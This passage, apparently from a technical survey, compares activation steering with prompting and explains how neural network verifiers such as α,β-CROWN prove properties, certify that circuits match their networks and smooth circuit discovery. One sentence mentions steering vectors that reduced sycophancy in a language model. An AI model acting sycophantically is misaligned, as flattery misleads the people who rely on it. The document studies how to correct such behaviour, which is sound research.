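Prompting easily outperformed the steering methods. The gap grew with model size because the larger Gemma followed prompts much better, while most steering methods improved little or got worse. Increasing the strength of a steering vector always made the model worse at following the instruction.

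The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better autoencoder features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly. As with the gender probes in Pythia-6.9B, finding where a model represents a concept was not enough to control its behaviour.

### Later answers to AxBench

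AxBench's autoencoder features had automatically generated labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the low scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to fix this by matching features to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On the larger Gemma, features for several subject areas scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting.

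The comparison somewhat favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so some of them may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage to a model and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the right label.

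In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) got a more promising result by studying why prompts work. They found that a prompt strongly changes the activations at some tokens and hardly affects others, whereas the usual formula uses the same α at every token. They trained a model to predict a separate strength for each token by imitating the effect of prompts, and report that this compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

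*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting for broad goals but fell further behind as the goals became more specific. Prompting worked about equally well at every level of specificity.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) directly tests whether finding a circuit helps change behaviour, which the work above does not. It builds steering vectors from connected autoencoder features in several layers and compares them with ordinary activation addition at the same layers. The circuit-based vectors reduced the unwanted behaviour while keeping perplexity near its normal level. Using several layers did not make the ordinary vectors more effective, and it badly damaged the model's fluency. The circuit-based effect needed only a few dozen edges. This is good evidence that the choice of features mattered as well as the choice of layers, at least for the behaviours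 tested, which included sycophancy.

Even with a well-tested circuit, steering may work only over a narrow range of strengths. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), removing a circuit for fear from a vision-language model reduced its recall of fear by 12.9 percentage points and changed its average recall of the other three classes by only half a point. Steering was less selective. At a strength of 0.5, the share of fear predictions rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. At a strength of 2, it reached 60.4%, but balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, fell from 61.1% to 36.8%.

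### Useful results or complete explanations

Researchers disagree about how much results like these should guide the field. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, argues for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work on real models and judge progress by measurable results, even if their understanding is partial. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, defends ambitious interpretability. He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and he expects this deeper understanding to hold up better when models change. Barez and colleagues list these as two of six research orientations in the field.

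The results from CircuitKIT and AxBench partly support the pragmatic side. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be useless for pruning, and prompting is often a better way to change what a model writes. Researchers who never compare their methods with baselines like prompting could spend years improving scores that don't predict anything useful.

Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a practical standard of this kind, judging an explanation by whether it helps experts notice a model's errors. He also insists that the explanation describe what really happened inside the model. In his example, a doctor asks why a model suggested iron deficiency and learns that it relied on an assumption about the patient's age group. The doctor knows the assumption is wrong for this patient and asks for a correction. The software then finds the responsible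 components, changes them and checks for side effects. The system is a proposal, so nobody yet knows whether current tools can find and correct errors this precisely.

Proponents of the ambitious approach can reply that none of these experiments tested a complete explanation. CircuitKIT's circuits contained most of the model, and some still performed poorly with the rest ablated. Their failure to improve fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about what a small circuit with known roles could do. A better example is bracket counting in the sparse transformers, where Gao and colleagues used their explanation to predict a mistake. A benchmark would reveal the same mistake only if it included the right kind of list.

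Complete explanations could take a long time, however, because sparse models are expensive to train and researchers have explained them only on simple tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that existing circuits for ordinary models generalise poorly to examples chosen to make them fail.

A direct comparison would help most to settle the dispute. Researchers could edit the same behaviour using a partial circuit, a necessary and sufficient circuit, and ordinary fine-tuning, then test all three edits on unfamiliar inputs. If the necessary and sufficient circuit led to more reliable edits, or helped researchers better predict where edits would fail, the extra work would be easier to justify. The comparison would still cover only the inputs tested.

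## Proving an output property for a region of inputs: α,β-CROWN

The experiments described so far cover only the inputs they were run on. Researchers in neural network verification, a largely separate field, try to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region. A verifier needs the network's weights and a precise statement of the property. It doesn't need or produce a circuit or any other explanation of the network.

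### Specifications and verdicts

A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a condition ψ that the outputs must satisfy. In the notation of Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the claim about a network f is

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

Verifiers look for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output breaks the condition. For this reason, specification files usually describe the forbidden outputs. There are three possible verdicts:

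- **unsat**: no counterexample exists, so the property holds for all of X;
- **sat**: the verifier has found a counterexample and returns it;
- **unknown**: the verifier gave up or ran out of time.

The most widely studied property is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a small distance ε of a chosen input. Other specifications concern physical quantities. For example, the ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and a specification for them can cover a range of aircraft states.

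Testing can find a counterexample but can't show that none exists. Suppose a network takes one input between 0 and 1 and violates its specification only on an interval 0.0001 wide. A thousand random samples would all miss that interval about 90% of the time.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The claim is that y never exceeds 0.6. It holds because y rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first half of the range and then stays at 0.5. Nobody can check a network with thousands of inputs by plotting it, so verifiers calculate bounds instead.

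The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each value from the ranges of the values before it. Here ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], the second ReLU lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the largest possible second value from the smallest first value, and vice versa, gives

y ∈ [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]

The upper bound is above 0.6, so the claim remains undecided. The bound is correct but loose, because y could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second, and both neurons receive the same x.

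CROWN avoids much of this looseness by bounding each neuron with straight lines, so the final bound is still a function of x. If a neuron's input z is never negative or never positive, its ReLU is already linear. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN uses the relaxation

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the first ReLU is simply x, and only the second is unstable. Because y subtracts the second ReLU, an upper bound on y needs the lower line:

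y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5) = (1 − α)x + 0.5α

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. A slope of 0 gives a useless bound of 1, a slope of 0.8 gives exactly 0.6, and a slope of 1 gives 0.5. Standard CROWN chooses the slopes by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN improves them by gradient descent (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*).

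In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the input. The maximum of that function over a box of inputs is easy to find, because it occurs where each input is at the end of its range that makes the function larger.

Splitting the region can also improve the bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x ≤ 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the second ReLU is x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The two halves cover the whole region, so the two bounds together prove the claim. Branch-and-bound repeats such splits until every piece has a good enough bound.

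| Method | Pieces | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals, split at 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Intervals, split at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, split at 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Interval bounds need five pieces because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same x. Tighter bounds take longer to calculate for each piece but require fewer pieces. In this small network, the right slope makes splitting unnecessary. In larger networks, errors from many relaxed neurons accumulate, so even the best slopes may leave a claim undecided.

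### How α,β-CROWN combines the steps

α,β-CROWN, whose current team is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, starts with α-CROWN bounds for the whole region. If these don't settle the claim, it can split an unstable neuron into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. It then calculates bounds for both cases and keeps splitting the undecided ones until it has an answer or runs out of time. (For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input ranges instead.)

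Splitting a neuron creates a difficulty. In the case x − 0.5 ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x, but the input box still runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is 1 again. The program has to make use of the condition x ≤ 0.5. Since 0.5 − x can't be negative in this case, adding any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound leaves the bound valid:

y ≤ x + β(0.5 − x)

With β = 0, the maximum over the box is 1. With β = 1, it is 0.5, which proves this case. β-CROWN includes such a term for every split neuron and optimises all the values of α and β together. Earlier verifiers could handle these conditions by solving a separate optimisation problem, called a linear program, for each case. α,β-CROWN avoids this, so it can process thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

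For hard problems, the program can also derive extra constraints that rule out combinations of neuron states or, if the network is small, pass the problem to a conventional solver. The 2025 version introduced a way to discard parts of a case that it has already proved. The developers report that this more than halved the running time when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

Branch-and-bound settles any claim about a ReLU network given unlimited time, but the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows about 10^90 cases. The problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Success therefore depends on having bounds good enough to rule out most cases early.

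### The verification competition

Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), and α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

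The networks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu, avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT, small transformers that classify images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

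The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a property is to prove, because the difficulty also depends on how much of the input can change. Some VGGNet-16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change.

The main track in 2025 had 16 benchmarks. These are the results for five of the seven verifiers:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 |
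| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 1,872 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 1,439 |

α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of the problems in the same 16 benchmarks in 2025, assuming they contained as many problems then as in 2026 (2,709). This success rate partly reflects which problems were in the main track. About 40% came from safeNLP, which uses tiny networks, and a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participating teams voted for it.

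SobolBox shows why a proof has to cover every input. It samples the input region, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers recorded 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, compared with five for NeuralSAT, two for CORA and none for α,β-CROWN.

By 2026, the main track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN came first among 13 verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

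One 2026 benchmark came from a much larger experiment, which ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each problem. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one wide network, 14.3% remained undecided, although the network was trained with a method meant to produce provable robustness.

That network classified 85.4% of test images correctly. For 60.3% of test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range would not alter the answer. A narrower network was slightly less accurate, at 83.5%, but α,β-CROWN could prove this for more of the images, at 66.0%. Developers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one they can prove more about.

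### Whether the verifier is right

Verifiers can have bugs, and two of the competition's benchmarks test for them. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. If a verifier reports that a property holds despite one of these counterexamples, its developers know it has made an error.

Verifiers may share code, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a result is correct. LeCates and Wu point out that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in 2025, both use the auto_LiRPA library to calculate bounds. A bug in that library could affect both. Luna, LeCates and Wu's implementation of α-CROWN in a different programming language, could serve as a cross-check.

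Rounding is another problem, because the mathematics assumes exact real numbers but computers round them. The usual verifiers therefore guarantee their bounds only up to rounding error. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

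The 2026 rules therefore require the input to lie exactly within the specified region. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result as evidence against another verifier's proof. This is a sensible compromise, though it doesn't make clear what a proof means when the true output is that close to the limit.

### Why transformers are harder

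In an ordinary ReLU network, each layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies activations by each other, first queries by keys to get scores, and then attention weights by values. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A verifier has to bound each of these steps, and loose bounds at an early step make the later bounds looser.

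Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds on products. Suppose a query coordinate q and a key coordinate k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product then satisfies two linear upper bounds:

qk ≤ A = 1 + q − k

qk ≤ B = 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1. Bound A gives 3, while bound B gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two bounds swap values. The earlier method always used the plane for A, even where B was much tighter.

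Taking the smaller of A and B at every point would be more accurate, but the result is no longer linear, and carrying both possibilities through the network would quickly produce too many cases. Liu and colleagues' solution is to express the minimum with a ReLU:

min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B)

They can then replace the ReLU with its lower line, as before, which gives the bound (1 − α)A + αB. The slope α sets the mix of the two planes. One version of their method chooses a plane by a simple rule, and the other uses an optimiser to search for better slopes.

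Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,400 robustness problems from ten models for sentiment analysis, including TinyBERT. On most of them, it was clearly more precise than the earlier method but somewhat slower. They studied only encoders, which classify text, and not models that generate text, such as GPT-2.

The transformers in VNN-COMP's ViT benchmark are also very small. They have two or three layers with three heads each, and GPT-2 small has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger one. The benchmark's transformers classify about 60% of their test images correctly. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind to make verification easier. The competition's image-generation benchmark, cGAN, includes larger transformers, but only five of their inputs can vary.

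### Splitting the work across two GPUs

Larger networks also need more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways to divide α,β-CROWN's work between two GPUs, both adapted from methods used to train large models.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound calculations across GPUs. For a network with a single layer of 262,144 hidden neurons, this reduced the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. For deeper networks, however, the tensor-parallel version had to use interval bounds at some intermediate layers. The final bounds for a six-layer network changed by as much as 792. They were still correct, but probably too loose to prove anything useful.

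Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs. Each GPU collects a layer's full weights just before using them and discards them afterwards. The bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% for wide networks.

This saving disappeared during branch-and-bound. In one test, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes α about 1.5 GB, because the program stores separate slopes for every case it processes at once. A small vision transformer likewise had 0.3 MB of weights but needed about 1 GB per GPU. To verify larger networks this way, developers will have to divide the slopes as well, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave for future work.

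### Regions made of text

Text cannot change by a tiny amount the way an image can, because words are discrete. Researchers often avoid this problem by verifying a region around the words' vectors. Such a proof covers replacing a word with a synonym, such as "good" with "great", only if the synonym's vector lies inside the region.

The safeNLP benchmark does something similar with whole sentences. One of its networks recognises questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated variations of each question, used the language model Sentence-BERT to turn each variation into a vector, and found the smallest box containing the vectors. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

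In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) work with the strings themselves. If the model is a black box, a proof may require running it on every string in the domain, which is infeasible even for fairly short texts. They argue that verification is practical only when the domain has a compact symbolic description. A finite automaton, which reads a string one token at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, can provide that description. For example, a small automaton could accept exactly the sentences that fit an IOI template.

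To analyse the model in the same way, Agarwal and colleagues approximate it with a weighted automaton. The automaton computes a value for a string by multiplying the transition weights along each path that reads it, together with weights for the path's first and last states, and adding the products. Researchers could then apply existing algorithms for combining and comparing automata to the approximation.

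The construction starts with a transformer that has one attention layer and no MLP. Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as a recurrent calculation that keeps a running total of the exponentials and a running average of the values. (The published formula divides by the total one time too many, but leaving out the last division fixes it.) They then fit the automaton to a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

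They also propose a test for black-box models that samples a model's output to check whether its distribution over texts is close to that of some weighted automaton. The test could help researchers decide whether the approximation is useful, but it isn't a proof about every string, because two distributions can be very close even if one occasionally produces a dangerous text that the other never does.

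### Choosing the property and the inputs

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give the example of an animal picture classifier that is meant to recognise dogs. If its developers could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, they probably wouldn't need a neural network. They can specify robustness instead, but a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, so robustness is useful only with evidence that the original answers are right.

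Some tasks do have a complete specification. Bollig describes a network with three hidden neurons that calculates the larger of two numbers, and the correct output is easy to state for every input. Most of the behaviours people worry about in language models, such as giving dangerous advice, are much more like recognising a dog, which has no such specification.

The region may also leave out inputs that occur in practice. MetaRoom, another VNN-COMP benchmark, tests whether an indoor robot still recognises objects when its camera moves. In its designers' example, the camera moves by up to 0.01 mm or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. A real robot's camera will move much further, and the proof doesn't apply to the resulting images.

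In safeNLP, a user may phrase the robot question in a way the designers' variations didn't include, and the vector for that phrasing may lie outside the box. The box can also contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, so a verifier may report a counterexample that no user could type. The proof covers only the small classifier, so the whole system can still fail if Sentence-BERT gives an unusual sentence a misleading vector.

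Developers don't have to define the right answer if they only want to check whether two networks agree, but they still have to choose the region of inputs on which the networks should match. Researchers have begun to apply verifiers to circuits in this way.

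## Certifying that a circuit matches its network

Researchers can compare a circuit with its network without specifying the correct outputs, because the full network's outputs serve as the reference. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, built this comparison into the search for circuits in image models. Their search removes a component only if α,β-CROWN can prove that the remaining circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's throughout a region of inputs.

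### Robust to what?

Let f_G(z) be the network's output on input z, and let f_C(z | a) be the circuit's output when the components outside it have the activations a. A circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

|f_C(z | a) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

with a held constant, usually at zero. The region consists of small boxes around a few chosen images, in which every input value can change by up to ε.

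To avoid depending on one constant, Hadad and colleagues define a second property. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen image x,

|f_C(x | a(z)) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where a(z) stands for the activations that the removed components have when the full network runs on z. Here the circuit's own input stays fixed and only the patched values vary.

The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) shows the difference. Suppose the circuit keeps only the first neuron. At x = 0.4 the second neuron is inactive, so a single test with zero ablation finds perfect agreement. Over a region, the largest differences are:

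| Region | Input varies, second neuron set to 0 | Input fixed at the centre, second neuron varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With δ = 0.2, the circuit has both properties in the lower region but is only patching-robust in the upper region. The second neuron is always active there, so setting it to zero changes a lot, whereas replacing its value with one from a nearby input changes fairly little.

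Patching robustness can also be a weak test. As the region shrinks, the patched values approach the original ones, and for a region of one point every circuit passes, even an empty one. In the upper region of the example, the empty circuit passes with no error because the network outputs 0.5 everywhere in that region. Resample ablation on IOI is a harsher test because it brings in activations from a sentence with different names. A patching-robust circuit tolerates small variations in the rest of the network, but the rest may still compute most of the output.

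### Two runs in one query

A verifier takes one network as input, but both definitions involve comparing two runs. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the runs into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding.

For input robustness, the larger network contains a full copy and a circuit copy that take the same input z. In the circuit copy, the removed components are set to constants. The specification requires the two copies' outputs to differ by at most δ. In the two-neuron example, the outputs differ by ReLU(z − 0.5), so the verifier has to bound that expression for z between 0.2 and 0.6.

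For patching robustness, the copies have separate inputs. The full copy runs on z and the circuit copy runs on x. Extra connections carry the removed components' activations from the full copy into the circuit copy. The verifier compares the circuit copy's output with f_G(x), a number calculated in advance. The proof of both properties at once uses three copies: one supplies the patches, one is the circuit, and one computes the full network's output on the circuit's input.

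### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network is always faithful to itself, so a guarantee of faithfulness is useful only for a reasonably small circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, using a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network combines all six components with exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Equal terms cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

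| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | What is still wasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₆ | v₆ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ cancel, so both can go |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v₂, v₄ | v₁ alone would do |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ | Nothing |

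(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of those five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

### Searching with a verifier

Each test of a candidate circuit is a verification query, which can take most of a minute, so the number of queries matters. The fastest search puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. A slower search tries removing the components one by one, and the slowest repeats such passes until it can remove nothing more. The table includes query counts for the team's smallest classifier, which has 34 neurons.

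| Search | Queries for n components | With n = 34 | Guarantee for any test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 6 | Ends at a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass | n | 34 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | Ends at a locally minimal circuit |

On the XOR network, the one-pass search deletes v₆ but then can't remove any of v₁ to v₅, whatever order it uses. Repeating the pass doesn't help, because the remaining excess can only be removed in pairs. The resulting circuit is five times as large as necessary.

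The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For example, v₁ alone gives the right answer, but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components never turns a pass into a failure. With a monotonic test, a single sweep over the components always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component only if removing it would make the current circuit fail, and removing it from any smaller circuit reached later would also cause a failure.

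They prove that a test is monotonic under three conditions:

- it requires input and patching robustness at the same time;
- the region that supplies the patches contains the region of inputs;
- any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could also come from a single input there.

The third condition is very strict. If two neurons both compute x, no input can make one equal 0.2 and the other 0.6. Trained networks contain many correlated neurons, and Hadad and colleagues do not report checking whether their networks meet the condition. Their guarantee of subset-minimality therefore depends on an assumption that probably fails in practice.

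A time limit weakens the guarantee further. The search can remove a component only if the verifier finishes its proof, and the team allowed 45 seconds of branch-and-bound per query, so some components may remain in a circuit because the verifier ran out of time.

### Finding the smallest circuit from what breaks it

A subset-minimal circuit can still be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. The search for the smallest one uses blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness.

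Suppose a network has components A, B, C and D. It needs A and either B or C, but it doesn't need D. The smallest blocking sets are {A} and {B, C}. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each. The smallest sets that do are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are also the smallest faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues prove that this relationship holds for every monotonic test.

Their algorithm removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then larger groups, and records each group whose removal breaks the network. A standard solver finds a minimum hitting set, which is the smallest set that includes a member of every recorded group, and the verifier tests it as a circuit. After the single removals in the example, the solver would return {A}, which fails but shows that any circuit needs at least one component. After the pairs, it would return {A, B} or {A, C}, which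 passes and must therefore be as small as possible.

The lower bound is useful even when the proposed circuit fails, because it limits how much smaller a faithful circuit could be than the one-pass result. But it is valid only if the verifier found a real counterexample for each blocking set, since a query that timed out doesn't show that removing the set breaks anything.

### Results on small image models

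Hadad and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and ten kinds of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), plus TaxiNet, which predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft. The components were neurons in the digit model and convolutional filters in the others. (The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit model in one place and 34 in another; its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

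The experiments searched for at least 100 circuits per model, each covering three images. For classifiers, the three images came from the same class. The sampled search required the circuit to match the network only on those images, while the provable search required a match throughout the boxes around them. Both searches used a single pass and zero ablation. α,β-CROWN then checked how many of the sampled circuits were also input-robust.

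| Model | Components | ε | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, provable | Time, provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the provable circuits were robust by construction. Their extra components are a small drawback by comparison. The sampled search took less than half a second but clearly missed these components.

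However, the sampled search is a weak baseline because it used no altered images. Testing a few hundred variations of each image, including some chosen to make the circuit and network disagree, would give no guarantee but might produce much more robust circuits in far less than 50 minutes. The paper's claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break sampled circuits is too strong, since 73.7% of those for CIFAR-10 were robust at ε = 0.007.

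Larger input regions tend to require larger circuits. When the team increased ε to 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the provable circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

In the main experiments, a certified classifier circuit could also choose a different class from the full network, because the output condition limits only the change in the correct class's logit. The limit is 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 on GTSRB. In an additional MNIST experiment, Hadad and colleagues required all ten logits to stay within 4 of the originals. The provable circuits then kept 28.1 neurons on average, or 83% of the network.

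The patching experiments compared circuits from zero ablation, mean ablation and the provable search:

| Model | ε | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation | Sizes: zero, mean, provable | Time, provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 48 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 90 min |
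| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 3 min |

The percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out, which were 31% of the circuits for the CIFAR-10 model. The provable circuits for that model kept 91% of the filters.

On MNIST, the provable circuits were smaller than the others, probably because the region was small and patches from almost identical images disturb the network less than zeros do. Halving ε to 0.005 shrank the provable circuits to 11.3 neurons, while those from zero ablation stayed at about 20.

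In the minimality experiment, the team took 50 single MNIST images, required both kinds of robustness and tried removing groups of up to three neurons. This can require 6,579 queries per image, which the team could run in parallel. Some one-pass circuits matched the lower bound on size, and some of the solver's proposals passed verification. The team excluded one image because the search returned an empty circuit. That circuit satisfied the conditions, which is a warning that the regions and tolerance can be too lenient to identify any mechanism.

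### The same circuit from a different dataset

The circuit a researcher finds can also depend on the examples they choose. Searching for a crocodile circuit with photos taken on land may turn up different neurons than searching with photos taken in water. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with randomised smoothing, which runs a program on many random variations of its input and takes a vote among the outputs.

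Their method works with an existing search program:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of votes against it is above τ, and otherwise abstain. Components in the last group are left out of the final circuit.

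The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces one image. A run deletes that image with probability p, and in that case the replacement makes no difference. One edit can therefore change a component's true vote share by at most 1 − p, and r edits can change it by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

which gives the largest number of edits covered:

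r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For image models, Anani and colleagues mainly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One edit can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one addition, removal or replacement in a dataset of 50 images. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the program estimates the shares from a finite number of runs.

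The same calculation shows a gap in the theorem. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged after the edit, but they prove only that the majority for each certified component stays on the same side, so the component cannot switch between "in" and "out". A component whose share falls from 0.96 to 0.56 still has a majority but no longer passes the threshold of 0.95, so the method would abstain and drop it.

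The paper applies the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task, and reports values of r between 8 and 59. The highest values require deleting 99% of the prompts on average, so a typical run keeps one prompt and about 37% of runs would keep none. The paper doesn't explain what the search returns for an empty dataset, although the votes from these runs could determine which edges pass.

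Smoothing is much cheaper than verification. Because the program can save each image's scores and reuse them, 1,000 runs on ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single run. These are some of the best results across circuit sizes:

| Model and test data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Share of components kept, ordinary | Share kept, certified |
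|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, comparing years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

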